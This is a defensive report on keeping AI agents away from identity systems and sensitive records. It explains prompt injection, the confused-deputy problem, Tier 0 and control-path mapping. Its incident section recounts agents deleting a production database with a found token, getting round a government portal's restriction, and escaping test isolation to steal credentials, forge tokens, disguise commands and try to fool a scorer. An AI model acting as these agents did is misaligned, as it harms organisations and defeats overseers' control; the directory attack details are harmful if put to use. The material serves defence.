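# Keeping AI agents away from identity systems and sensitive data stores

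## How an AI agent comes to hold access to identity systems and data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human intervention. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query or a command line. Organisations now run agents inside their own networks for work such as sorting support tickets, approving purchases and installing patches. Agents need access to do any of this work, and they get it through credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. A token is a digital pass, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a service without signing in again.

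Two kinds of system on such a network need more protection than the rest: identity systems, which decide who may do what, and stores of health, payroll and customer records, whose contents can't be made private again once leaked. An organisation's protected systems are those of either kind that it decides no agent may reach directly. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to keep agents to low-risk tasks for now.

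### One sign-in, step by step

Take an employee who opens her company's expenses application. The application does not check her password. It leaves that to the identity provider, the service that checks who a user or program is and issues the tokens other systems accept as proof. The steps below follow NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US standards institute:

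1. Some time beforehand, the organisation creates an account for her, ties it to the means by which she can prove herself (a password and a security key, say) and makes it available to the identity provider.
2. She opens the application, which asks the identity provider to authenticate her.
3. She proves who she is to the identity provider.
4. The identity provider creates an assertion, a statement that she has authenticated, with whatever details about her the application is entitled to see.
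5. The assertion travels across the network to the application.
6. The application checks it against the identity provider's cryptographic key and opens a session for her.

An assertion is one form of token. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares the issuer of tokens to a passport office and the system that receives them to a bouncer. The receiving system applies its own access rules but relies on the issuer to establish a user's identity. Anyone who can make the issuer produce tokens of their choosing can therefore enter the receiving system as any user.

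### The directory and what depends on it

An identity provider usually relies on a directory, the database of accounts. On company networks the most common one is Microsoft's Active Directory. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Active Directory Domain Services*, it holds user accounts' names, passwords and phone numbers, along with entries for servers, printers and computers, and it lets people reach resources across the network after a single logon. Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* defines a domain controller as a server that runs this directory. Each domain controller keeps a complete copy of its domain's data and passes every change on to the others in the domain. A thief therefore needs only one of them to get at every account in the domain, and a malicious change made on one spreads to the rest.

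In Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, a program signs in with a service principal, the equivalent of a person's user account, and the principal's permissions determine what the program may do. One type of service principal, the managed identity, spares developers from handling a password or key. An organisation can store its remaining passwords and keys in one place with a secrets vault, which controls and records access to them. HashiCorp, which sells such a vault, says that secrets are otherwise usually scattered across environment variables, configuration files, software build systems and developers' workstations.

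Control of the directory matters because every file server, mailbox and business application that trusts it relies on it to verify who is signing in. An intruder who runs the directory can reset a password, create an account or join a group, and those systems will accept the change as genuine. The same six agencies write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) that such an intruder can bypass other controls, open email, file servers and critical applications at will, and often reach cloud services through Entra ID. Some intruders stay for months or years, and removing them can require resetting every user's password or even rebuilding the directory. Security staff class the systems with this kind of power, and whatever controls those systems, as Tier 0. The payroll database is only as safe as these systems, because an intruder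 who controls them can sign in as the payroll manager.

### One agent request, step by step

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers keep their code in repositories. A user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one repository. What follows is a loop:

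1. The software around the model sends it the task, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model picks a tool and writes a structured request: the tool's name and the details it needs, here the repository whose issues it wants.
3. Ordinary code reads that request and runs the tool. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."
4. The tool presents a credential to GitHub, in this case the user's access token.
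5. GitHub checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then returns the issues.
6. The text of the issues goes back to the model, which chooses the next call or writes its answer.

At step 5, the target system checks the credential. It has no information about the task and cannot distinguish a request that began with the user from one that began with a mistake by the model or a sentence a stranger typed into an issue.

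The credential also gives the assistant far more access than the job needs. With the older, broad type of GitHub token, Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that the assistant can use in every repository the user can reach, including 16 that can write. The summary needs two read-only tools on one repository. This breaks least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. A narrower token exists that would be enough for this task. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. People grant the broad token because they are tired of granting narrow ones or expect to get tired of it.

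### Where the agent's authority comes from

In the GitHub example, the agent acts with its user's authority. It works inside her session or with her token and can do whatever that session or token allows, which is often everything she can do. The danger therefore depends on who starts the agent. An assistant launched by a payroll manager can read the payroll. If a domain administrator launches the same assistant from her administrative session, it can alter the directory, even though nobody decided to let an agent do that.

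An agent can instead have its own account, such as a service principal, with assigned permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate prefers this arrangement and recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. A separate account can still have more permissions than the agent needs. The directorate's guidance gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

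In the remaining route, nobody grants the agent access. An agent with a command line can read the files on the machine where it runs, including those that hold the scattered secrets in HashiCorp's list. A database password in a configuration file works for any program that presents it, and a key that several programs share and nobody changes is especially useful to whoever finds it. This route is the hardest to see in advance, because a review of the agent's permissions will not list a password that the agent came across by accident.

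### Hijacked, overstepping and hostile agents

An agent that holds access can do harm in three distinct situations, and defences that work in one may be worthless in another.

A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has placed in content it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

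An agent can overstep without an attacker directing it. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause reboots. This meets the target, but in a way the operator would never have approved. Milder overstepping may be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

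Some agents work for an intruder from the start. Suppose a criminal buys a clerk's password and gives it to his own agent. In Active Directory, any user can ask a domain controller for a ticket to a service that runs under an ordinary account. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key derived from that account's password, so the agent can guess passwords offline until one decrypts it. If the service account belongs to the domain administrators' group, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns some do, the agent then has control of the whole directory. A chain like this, in which control of one system or account gives control of another, is called a control path. Following control paths is patient, repetitive work of the kind people build agents to do.

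In the first two situations, the organisation picks the model, writes its instructions and issues its credentials. It does none of this for an attacker's agent, so it has to rely on its network and systems to block the agent's requests.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection. They place text in material the agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow them instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A firm asks a model to score CVs against its requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so.

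His title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the firm's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions helps, and so does marking which passages are data. Filters for known phrases help less, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate the database attack.

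*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents are useful partly because they pick up instructions as they work. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. If it is summarising one issue and reads that the problem depends on another, its user may well want it to summarise both. A model that ignored everything it read would resist injection but be of little use. Whether an instruction is a helpful adjustment or an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and present agents are poor at establishing where text came from.

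Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The May 2026 guidance gives a hypothetical but ordinary example. An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had considered a risk, and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent modifies contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert fires, and the fraud takes longer to notice because the logs show a trusted agent doing procurement.

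The finance system in this story worked as designed when it honoured a valid credential. The fault was that the credential allowed too much and nobody checked again after the first day. In a second scenario from the guidance, which involves no compromised tool, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider does not have permission to delete them.

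Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", one that no repair will make safe. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. For an agent with administrative tools on a domain controller, the worst outcome is the loss of the whole directory.

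### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an access control

An organisation can write "never open the payroll database" into the agent's standing instructions. Unlike an access control, which blocks a request whatever the requester intends, this instruction is only more text for the model to weigh. If someone hijacks the agent, the instruction competes with the attacker's text in the same input. An overstepping agent may disregard it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. An attacker's own agent will not have the instruction, because the attacker writes that agent's instructions.

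Models obey such instructions most of the time, which makes the instructions look stronger than they are. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, after 100 attempts, and above 99% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, but that probably favours the attacker, who can search for wordings that work and reuse them.

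Written prohibitions still help prevent accidents, and the agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard constraints. But the barrier itself has to be outside the model. Segmentation divides a network or cloud environment into zones and blocks all traffic between them that the organisation has not expressly allowed. A broker holds the credentials for a protected system and passes on only permitted requests from the agent. A policy decision point allows or refuses each request by fixed rules, and just-in-time access grants a permission for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. A hijacked model can still request the payroll table, but these controls determine whether the agent gets it.

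## What happened when agents reached credentials, directories and records

Four cases from 2026 show how agents got credentials and data that nobody meant them to have. The agents' operators intended no harm in the first three cases, but attackers ran the agents in the last.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It had written safety rules into its coding agent's instructions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, on 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on, and its backups.

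PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's cloud host, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume with a single request that took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not realise that it could also delete production disks.

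Crane noticed quickly and reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

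Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that people who deleted a volume through the company's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API (the interface for software), which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the company is also reassessing how finely its tokens can limit permissions.

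Part of Crane's account relies on a "confession" he got by asking the agent why it had done this. Frank Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that the account is therefore not fully reliable. He is right, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and may not match what produced the action. But the facts about access don't depend on the confession, since Abdelwahab confirms both the long-lived token on disk and the immediate deletion.

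The rule the agent quotes in its confession forbids destructive git commands, which alter a project's stored code history, unless the user requests them. Deleting a disk at Railway is not a git command. Crane doesn't mention this and reads the rule as covering the deletion, as most people would, but whoever writes such rules has to foresee each dangerous act. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had foreseen it.

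### The Medicare statistics portal

PocketOS chose the agent that deleted its data, but Services Australia had no say over the agent that opened its files in June 2026. Services Australia administers the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent failed to get information it had requested from the portal, then found a way round the restriction and opened files that were not public. It also visited three other government websites, where officials say it looked only at public information.

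The damage appears to have been small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed any.

Detection went much worse. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian government systems missed the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why. OpenAI found out in August, about two months after the intrusion, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it sent a message to a general Services Australia inbox. The agency later referred the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest there were also delays within the Australian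 government.

It made little difference to Services Australia that OpenAI meant no harm. The portal itself still had to enforce the restriction on every file, as it would against an attacker's agent. When the restriction failed, Australia depended on the agent's owner to notice and report the failure.

### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on an unrelated task. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In an incident report published in August, OpenAI said it had run the test in an isolated environment and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal store that many of OpenAI's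 research workloads accessed with the same credential.

OpenAI had warnings starting in May, when agents on training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store. By the end of that month, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had caused the store to fail, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again, and they soon found another flaw in the store that let them send requests to outside sites.

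On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It checked that they allowed changes to the site and posted them on the message board, where agents on other test runs could pick them up. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a specially built data file that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose its configuration, including credentials. OpenAI's timeline puts that disclosure at 04:38 and the posting of live production credentials on the board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server that afternoon. From one server where they could run commands, they gained administrative access across several clusters, the groups of servers that run the company's services, in under 13 hours.

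The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the components that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its staff messaging platform and its VPN, the private network that staff join from outside. They used the VPN credentials to enroll an outside machine in that network and get past the restrictions protecting the company's code. One agent forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material and then downloaded a private file from a user's account.

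Philipp Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected with test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

Agents got into OpenAI's identity systems too. On 19 July, in a separate test, they found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of the store anyone could read, and used it to make themselves administrator tokens. In another escalation that day, agents gained control of a cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets vault and its cloud identity and access service. An alert about unusual identity-related requests finally led responders to the activity. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind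 it. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI-evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their exercises, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents targeted Hugging Face only because it might hold something useful.

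Many of the exercises were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 were never solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The PocketOS and Medicare agents had also been blocked, the first by a credential that didn't work and the second by a denied request. These cases suggest that agents are likely to overstep when a task is blocked, though that doesn't excuse what they did. A persistent agent that finds one route blocked has a reason to try others, so a barrier that covers only the obvious route may do little good.

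OpenAI also reports evidence that written instructions help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it ran the same kind of test with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the baseline. Even if outside testers confirm that figure, it applies only to agents whose operators use such a setup.

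METR's investigation also has limits. Its team spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were each extremely long. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs available to its monitors and graders. Defenders should still prefer the target system's records to an agent's account of what it did.

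OpenAI concludes that cutting off the agents' direct internet access was not enough while they could still reach a shared store that had access. The store was meant to limit the agents' contact with the outside world. It needed isolation as strong as theirs, and there was no independent barrier behind it.

### Attackers' agents in cloud directories

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published its code in July 2026. By November, Microsoft had seen state-backed and criminal groups using it without the permission of system owners.

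@IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese summary of Microsoft's November report, explains how ARTEX runs. An operator defines the target, and a model breaks the job into goals that the software can check. A planner agent issues short orders, which worker agents carry out with ordinary hacking tools. The workers record their findings, which the planner uses to choose the next order. This repeats until the agents reach the goal or hit a limit. The operator can plug in any language model, including one with its built-in refusals removed.

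Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that an agent searched GitHub for client secrets, the passwords that applications use to sign in. Five minutes after it began, the agent took data from an organisation's Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets vault. The vault presumably worked as designed, since a valid secret would make the agent look like an application with permission to read it. Even a security team that learned of the leak at once would have had to withdraw the secret within those five minutes to prevent the theft.

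Other attacks targeted the directory itself. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, several times gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. @IT describes a case in which the attackers added a credential to an application and then assigned the Global Administrator role, which gives its holder control of the whole Entra ID directory. An application that can assign that role is therefore as powerful as the directory's administrators, whatever its intended purpose.

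The security firm Huntress watched an application give itself the top administrator role at one organisation on 15 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The intruders also planted new application secrets that would not expire until 2028. Resetting every employee's password would not have locked the intruders out, because the secrets belonged to applications.

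The same group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of them failed, and account lockouts stopped almost 98%. Help Net Security mentions the three-hour figure alongside these attempts, but the group must have gained its quick entries another way. It had far more success with application credentials stolen from the software supplier ConnectWise. A program signs in with no person present, so controls that require someone to approve the login on a phone don't apply.

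It is hard to say how much of this depended on AI. Microsoft says ARTEX needs little human help and adds no new attack techniques. Tom's Hardware reports that the sign-ins went through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked like a script working down a list, so ordinary automation could explain that part of the speed. The agents' contribution is clearer in steps where each move depends on the result of the last, such as working out what a stolen secret gives access to.

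Agents of this kind are also easy to notice for now. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries rapidly and does not try to hide them by default. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre finds agentic attack tools in general similarly easy to notice, but warns that future ones may be built for stealth.

### Routes in, and how often agents take them

Misplaced credentials gave access in a file on disk at PocketOS, in a public dataset at Hugging Face and in public code in the key-vault theft. Any program that found them could use them. At the Medicare portal, a restriction failed. Software flaws gave the agents further access at Hugging Face, and in Entra ID a control path led from an application to the directory's highest role. A review of the agents' assigned permissions would not have revealed any of these routes.

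No outsider hijacked someone else's agent with text in any of these cases. The message board case came closest, since OpenAI says messages between agents helped draw them away from their assigned goal, but those messages came from other OpenAI agents. These incidents neither strengthen nor weaken the argument for guarding against prompt injection, which has to be based on how language models work and on tests.

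These cases also can't show how often agents reach protected systems. Crane's case became public because he was angry and posted about it, and Australia learned of its own case only because OpenAI reported it. If an agent read a payroll file and moved on, the incident would probably never become public. Nobody publishes accounts of the days when an agent with broad access did its work properly, either. The times of five minutes and three hours are among the fastest results of one campaign, so they show how quickly an attack can go but not how quickly it usually does. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful" in that campaign.

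Only the Hugging Face case includes even a rough count of all the agents running. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so the 700 or so that joined the attack were at most a few percent. The agents had their safeguards switched off, many had been given exercises they could not solve, and the model behind most of the attack had been trained for persistence. An agent sorting invoices in an office works under very different conditions, and no comparable count exists for agents like that.

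## Choosing the identity systems no agent should reach

In their May 2026 guidance, six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, warn against giving agents broad access to critical systems, but they don't name those systems. They present the warning as temporary, until security practices and test methods for agents mature, and some of their other advice assumes that a few agents will have real power anyway. For example, they want a person to approve system resets and deletions of critical records, and that approval would be unnecessary if no agent could carry out these actions.

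Their rule that organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges comes close to covering identity systems. An agent that controls the directory can change any account's privileges, including its own, so the rule keeps agents away from the directory. The rule is less helpful for backup servers and systems that install software, which may also let an agent change its privileges, depending on what else they control. Long before agents existed, Windows administrators had a method for working out which systems allow this.

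### Tier 0 and the enterprise access model

Microsoft's 2012 tier model sorts a Windows network into three levels. Tier 0 holds whatever controls identities, Tier 1 holds servers and business applications, and Tier 2 holds staff computers. Nothing in a lower tier may control anything in a higher one. Under Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, domain administrators cannot sign in to less secure machines, such as ordinary servers, because those machines may then hold credentials that a thief could use.

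The Australian Signals Directorate points out that lower tiers may still use the services of higher ones. Agents depend on this because they need tokens from the identity provider for most of their work. Keeping an agent out of the identity provider means limiting it to requesting these tokens, with no access to the provider's settings, accounts or keys.

The tier model suited companies that ran everything on their own premises. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* replaced it with three planes that also cover cloud services. The control plane, which replaces Tier 0, contains the systems that control access. The management plane consists of the tools IT staff use to deploy and configure systems, and the data/workload plane contains business applications and their data. Microsoft's newer version, *Design an enterprise access architecture*, lists agents alongside staff, customers and ordinary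 applications as one of the general routes into a company's systems. Microsoft keeps the rule that lower levels must not control higher ones, so an agent on such a route should control nothing in the control plane, although Microsoft doesn't put it that way.

Both models are vague about where the top level ends. In *What is Tier Zero*, Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023) note that Microsoft's original definition first refers to "direct control" of identities and then to "direct or indirect" control. They write for SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping control paths, and define Tier 0 as "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". A security dependency is anything whose compromise could help an attacker compromise the system that relies on it. The physical machine that hosts a domain controller is one, and so is an administrator's password, even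 if she also needs a hardware key to sign in. Under the clean source principle, every dependency must be as secure as the system that relies on it.

By this test, an agent running on a domain administrator's workstation is a security dependency of the whole directory, whatever permissions the organisation gave the agent.

### What control of each identity system gives

A domain controller stores a hash, or scrambled version, of every account's password. On networks that still accept Microsoft's older NTLM sign-in method, a thief can sign in with the hash alone. With the hash of the KRBTGT account, a thief can forge a sign-in ticket for any user. Domain controllers also hold backup keys that nobody can change, and the Australian Signals Directorate reports that Microsoft's only supported remedy if they are stolen is to build a new domain and move every user to it. An intruder can get the hashes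 without signing in to a domain controller by using an account with permission to replicate the directory, which domain controllers use to copy changes to one another. Every account with that permission therefore belongs on the list.

For a cloud directory, the equivalent is administration of the identity provider. In Entra ID, that means the Global Administrator role. SpecterOps' *Tier Zero Members* adds the roles whose holders can obtain it, such as Privileged Role Administrator. Microsoft does not let agent identities, the accounts it created for AI agents, hold either role. It reasons that such powers are meant for a human administrator who acts with care.

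Microsoft Entra blocks some dangerous permissions for agent identities, but not all of them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher tried to assign 1,041 permissions on 79 services to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are probably harmless, but Compass Security classes six of them as dangerous or relevant to Tier 0, and some had much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft blocks. Microsoft expects to revise its lists, so these counts will go out of date, but an organisation still needs its own list of permissions that it won't grant to agents.

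The roles that administer agents belong on the list too. In Entra, an agent's credentials are attached to a blueprint, a template that many agents can share, and whoever can add a credential to the blueprint can sign in as any of those agents. Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role originally also let its holder take ownership of service principals unrelated to agents and act with their permissions. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026), Microsoft learned of the flaw on 1 March 2026 and patched it on 9 April. A blueprint can also belong to an outside supplier, which keeps the credentials in its own directory. If that supplier's agent holds one of the six permissions, the supplier's systems become part of the customer's Tier 0.

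Token-signing keys give the same power and leave less evidence. Many companies extend their own sign-in to cloud services with Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which signs each assertion with a private key. Anyone who copies the key can write valid assertions for any user, even after that user's password is changed. Some cloud services also rely on AD FS to confirm that the user has passed a second check, such as a code on a phone, so the thief gets past that check too. The forged assertions never pass through the AD FS server, so its logs don't record them. Intruders used this technique in the SolarWinds attack, and the agents at Hugging Face did something similar when they forged a token with the company's signing material.

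A certificate authority issues certificates, which a user or computer can present instead of a password. An administrator of the authority can copy its private key and make certificates for anyone. These certificates keep working after a password change, until they expire or someone revokes them. A hardware security module prevents copying by performing cryptographic operations without releasing the key, but an agent that administers the authority could still order certificates from it. An agent may not even need administrator access, because a common mistake in the templates that govern certificate requests lets any user request a certificate in someone else's name. Anyone who can edit those templates could introduce that mistake, so permission to edit them counts as control of the authority.

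Directory synchronisation servers link the company's own directory to the cloud one. In the default configuration of Microsoft's product, Entra Connect, one account can copy every password hash from Active Directory. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in its 2024 guidance that an intruder could use a second account to set a Global Administrator's password in Entra ID. Control of this server could therefore give control of both directories. The second account holds the Directory Synchronization Accounts role. As of June 2026, Microsoft still listed that role among those agents may hold, but an organisation should not grant it to them.

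Access to a secrets vault is as powerful as the most powerful secret in it. SpecterOps puts privileged access management systems, the vaults that hold administrators' passwords, in Tier 0 from the start, but a vault that holds only the password to a test database can stay off the list. Key-management services, unlike vaults, sign or decrypt data on request without releasing the key. An agent that can request signatures with the identity provider's key can still make tokens without a copy of it, so permission to use such a key also counts as control.

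### Systems that control them indirectly

Many companies run their domain controllers as virtual machines. Administrators of the hypervisor, the software that runs these machines, can access everything inside them. In the cloud, the owner of a virtual machine has equivalent power. Compass Security found no limits on the roles, including Owner, that an agent identity could hold over resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. If a company hosts a domain controller there and makes an agent its owner, the agent controls the domain despite Microsoft's block on directory roles.

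A backup of a domain controller contains the same password hashes as the original. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that backups are sometimes stored on ordinary file shares with weaker protection. By default, members of Active Directory's Backup Operators group can read every file on a domain controller, whatever the file's permissions.

Device-management systems install software on many machines at once, so whoever controls one can run code on every machine it manages. Security monitoring software often gives the same power. As Knudsen and colleagues explain, many such products let analysts run commands on a machine remotely. If a company installs one on its domain controllers, anyone who can issue those commands controls the domain. That would include an agent the security team uses to investigate alerts, if the team has also given it access to these response functions.

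Deployment pipelines, which automatically build, test and install new software versions, are the indirect route closest to agents' everyday work. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* reports that service principals often sit behind pipelines and that many hold directory roles or other powerful permissions. The code-hosting site that feeds the pipeline can matter as much. For GitHub, SpecterOps' *Tier Zero* counts anyone who can change sign-on settings, define roles or install applications for the whole organisation. It also counts anyone with administrative access to every repository, because they can reach every secret stored there.

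Some routes are hard to guess. Alex Weinert, chief product officer of the identity-security firm Semperis, mentions personnel records that silently grant access. If a directory automatically adds everyone with the job title "systems administrator" to an administrators' group, an agent that edits job titles in the HR system can create an administrator. Another route is a trust between two domains, an arrangement by which one accepts the other's users. An intruder who controls a domain controller on either side can cross the trust, even if it officially works in only one direction. Microsoft's incident responders list badly configured trusts, permission lists, email-server permissions and Group Policy (centrally set rules for Windows machines) among the ways intruders gain higher privileges.

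### Finding every control path

No general list will contain every system that matters in a particular company. This procedure finds them:

1. Write down every system and account that can issue or alter credentials. This is the starting set.
2. For each member, find everything that controls it, meaning whatever can administer it, host it, install software on it, read its secrets or change its permissions.
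3. Add those systems and accounts to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new members until a round adds nothing.

If S<sub>n</sub> is the set after n rounds, then S<sub>n+1</sub> = S<sub>n</sub> ∪ {x : x controls some y in S<sub>n</sub>}. The set can only grow, and an organisation has a finite number of systems, so the procedure always ends. An agent is in the final set exactly when a chain of control of any length leads from it to a starting member.

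The procedure treats each kind of control as enough for an attack, although some attacks need two things at once, such as a password and a hardware key. It will therefore include some systems that could do no harm alone. Including them is safer than leaving them out, because an attacker who already has the hardware key needs only the password.

Nobody can trace control by hand on a network with thousands of accounts. BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, maps who controls what in Active Directory, and both attackers and defenders use it. SpecterOps sells an enterprise version that doesn't add every chain of control to the protected set. It starts with the most powerful groups and roles, adds their members, and then adds the containers and policies that govern those members. It reports any remaining control from outside that set as a path to fix. This approach works well for agents. If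 an agent turns up in the set, the organisation should remove the permission that put it there.

The clean source principle makes it very hard for an organisation to accept the agent as a member of Tier 0 and guard it accordingly. Text can hijack an agent, so everything the agent reads is one of its security dependencies. The next round of the procedure therefore has to add everyone who can write that text to Tier 0, including customers if the agent reads their emails.

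### A worked example with eight systems

Suppose a company has the eight systems below. A development team lets a coding agent merge changes into the team's repository without review, but nobody has given the agent access to the directory.

| System | What it can do to the others |
|---|---|
| Domain controller | Holds the accounts and passwords that all the others rely on |
| Synchronisation server | Copies password hashes from the domain controller and sets passwords in the cloud |
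| Backup server | Copies and restores the domain controller's disk |
| Device-management server | Installs software on the domain controller, the synchronisation server and the backup server |
| Deployment pipeline | Installs the expenses application, and publishes packages through the device-management server |
| Code repository | Supplies the build instructions that the pipeline runs |
| Coding agent | Merges changes into the repository |
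| Expenses application | Nothing; it relies on the domain controller to sign users in |

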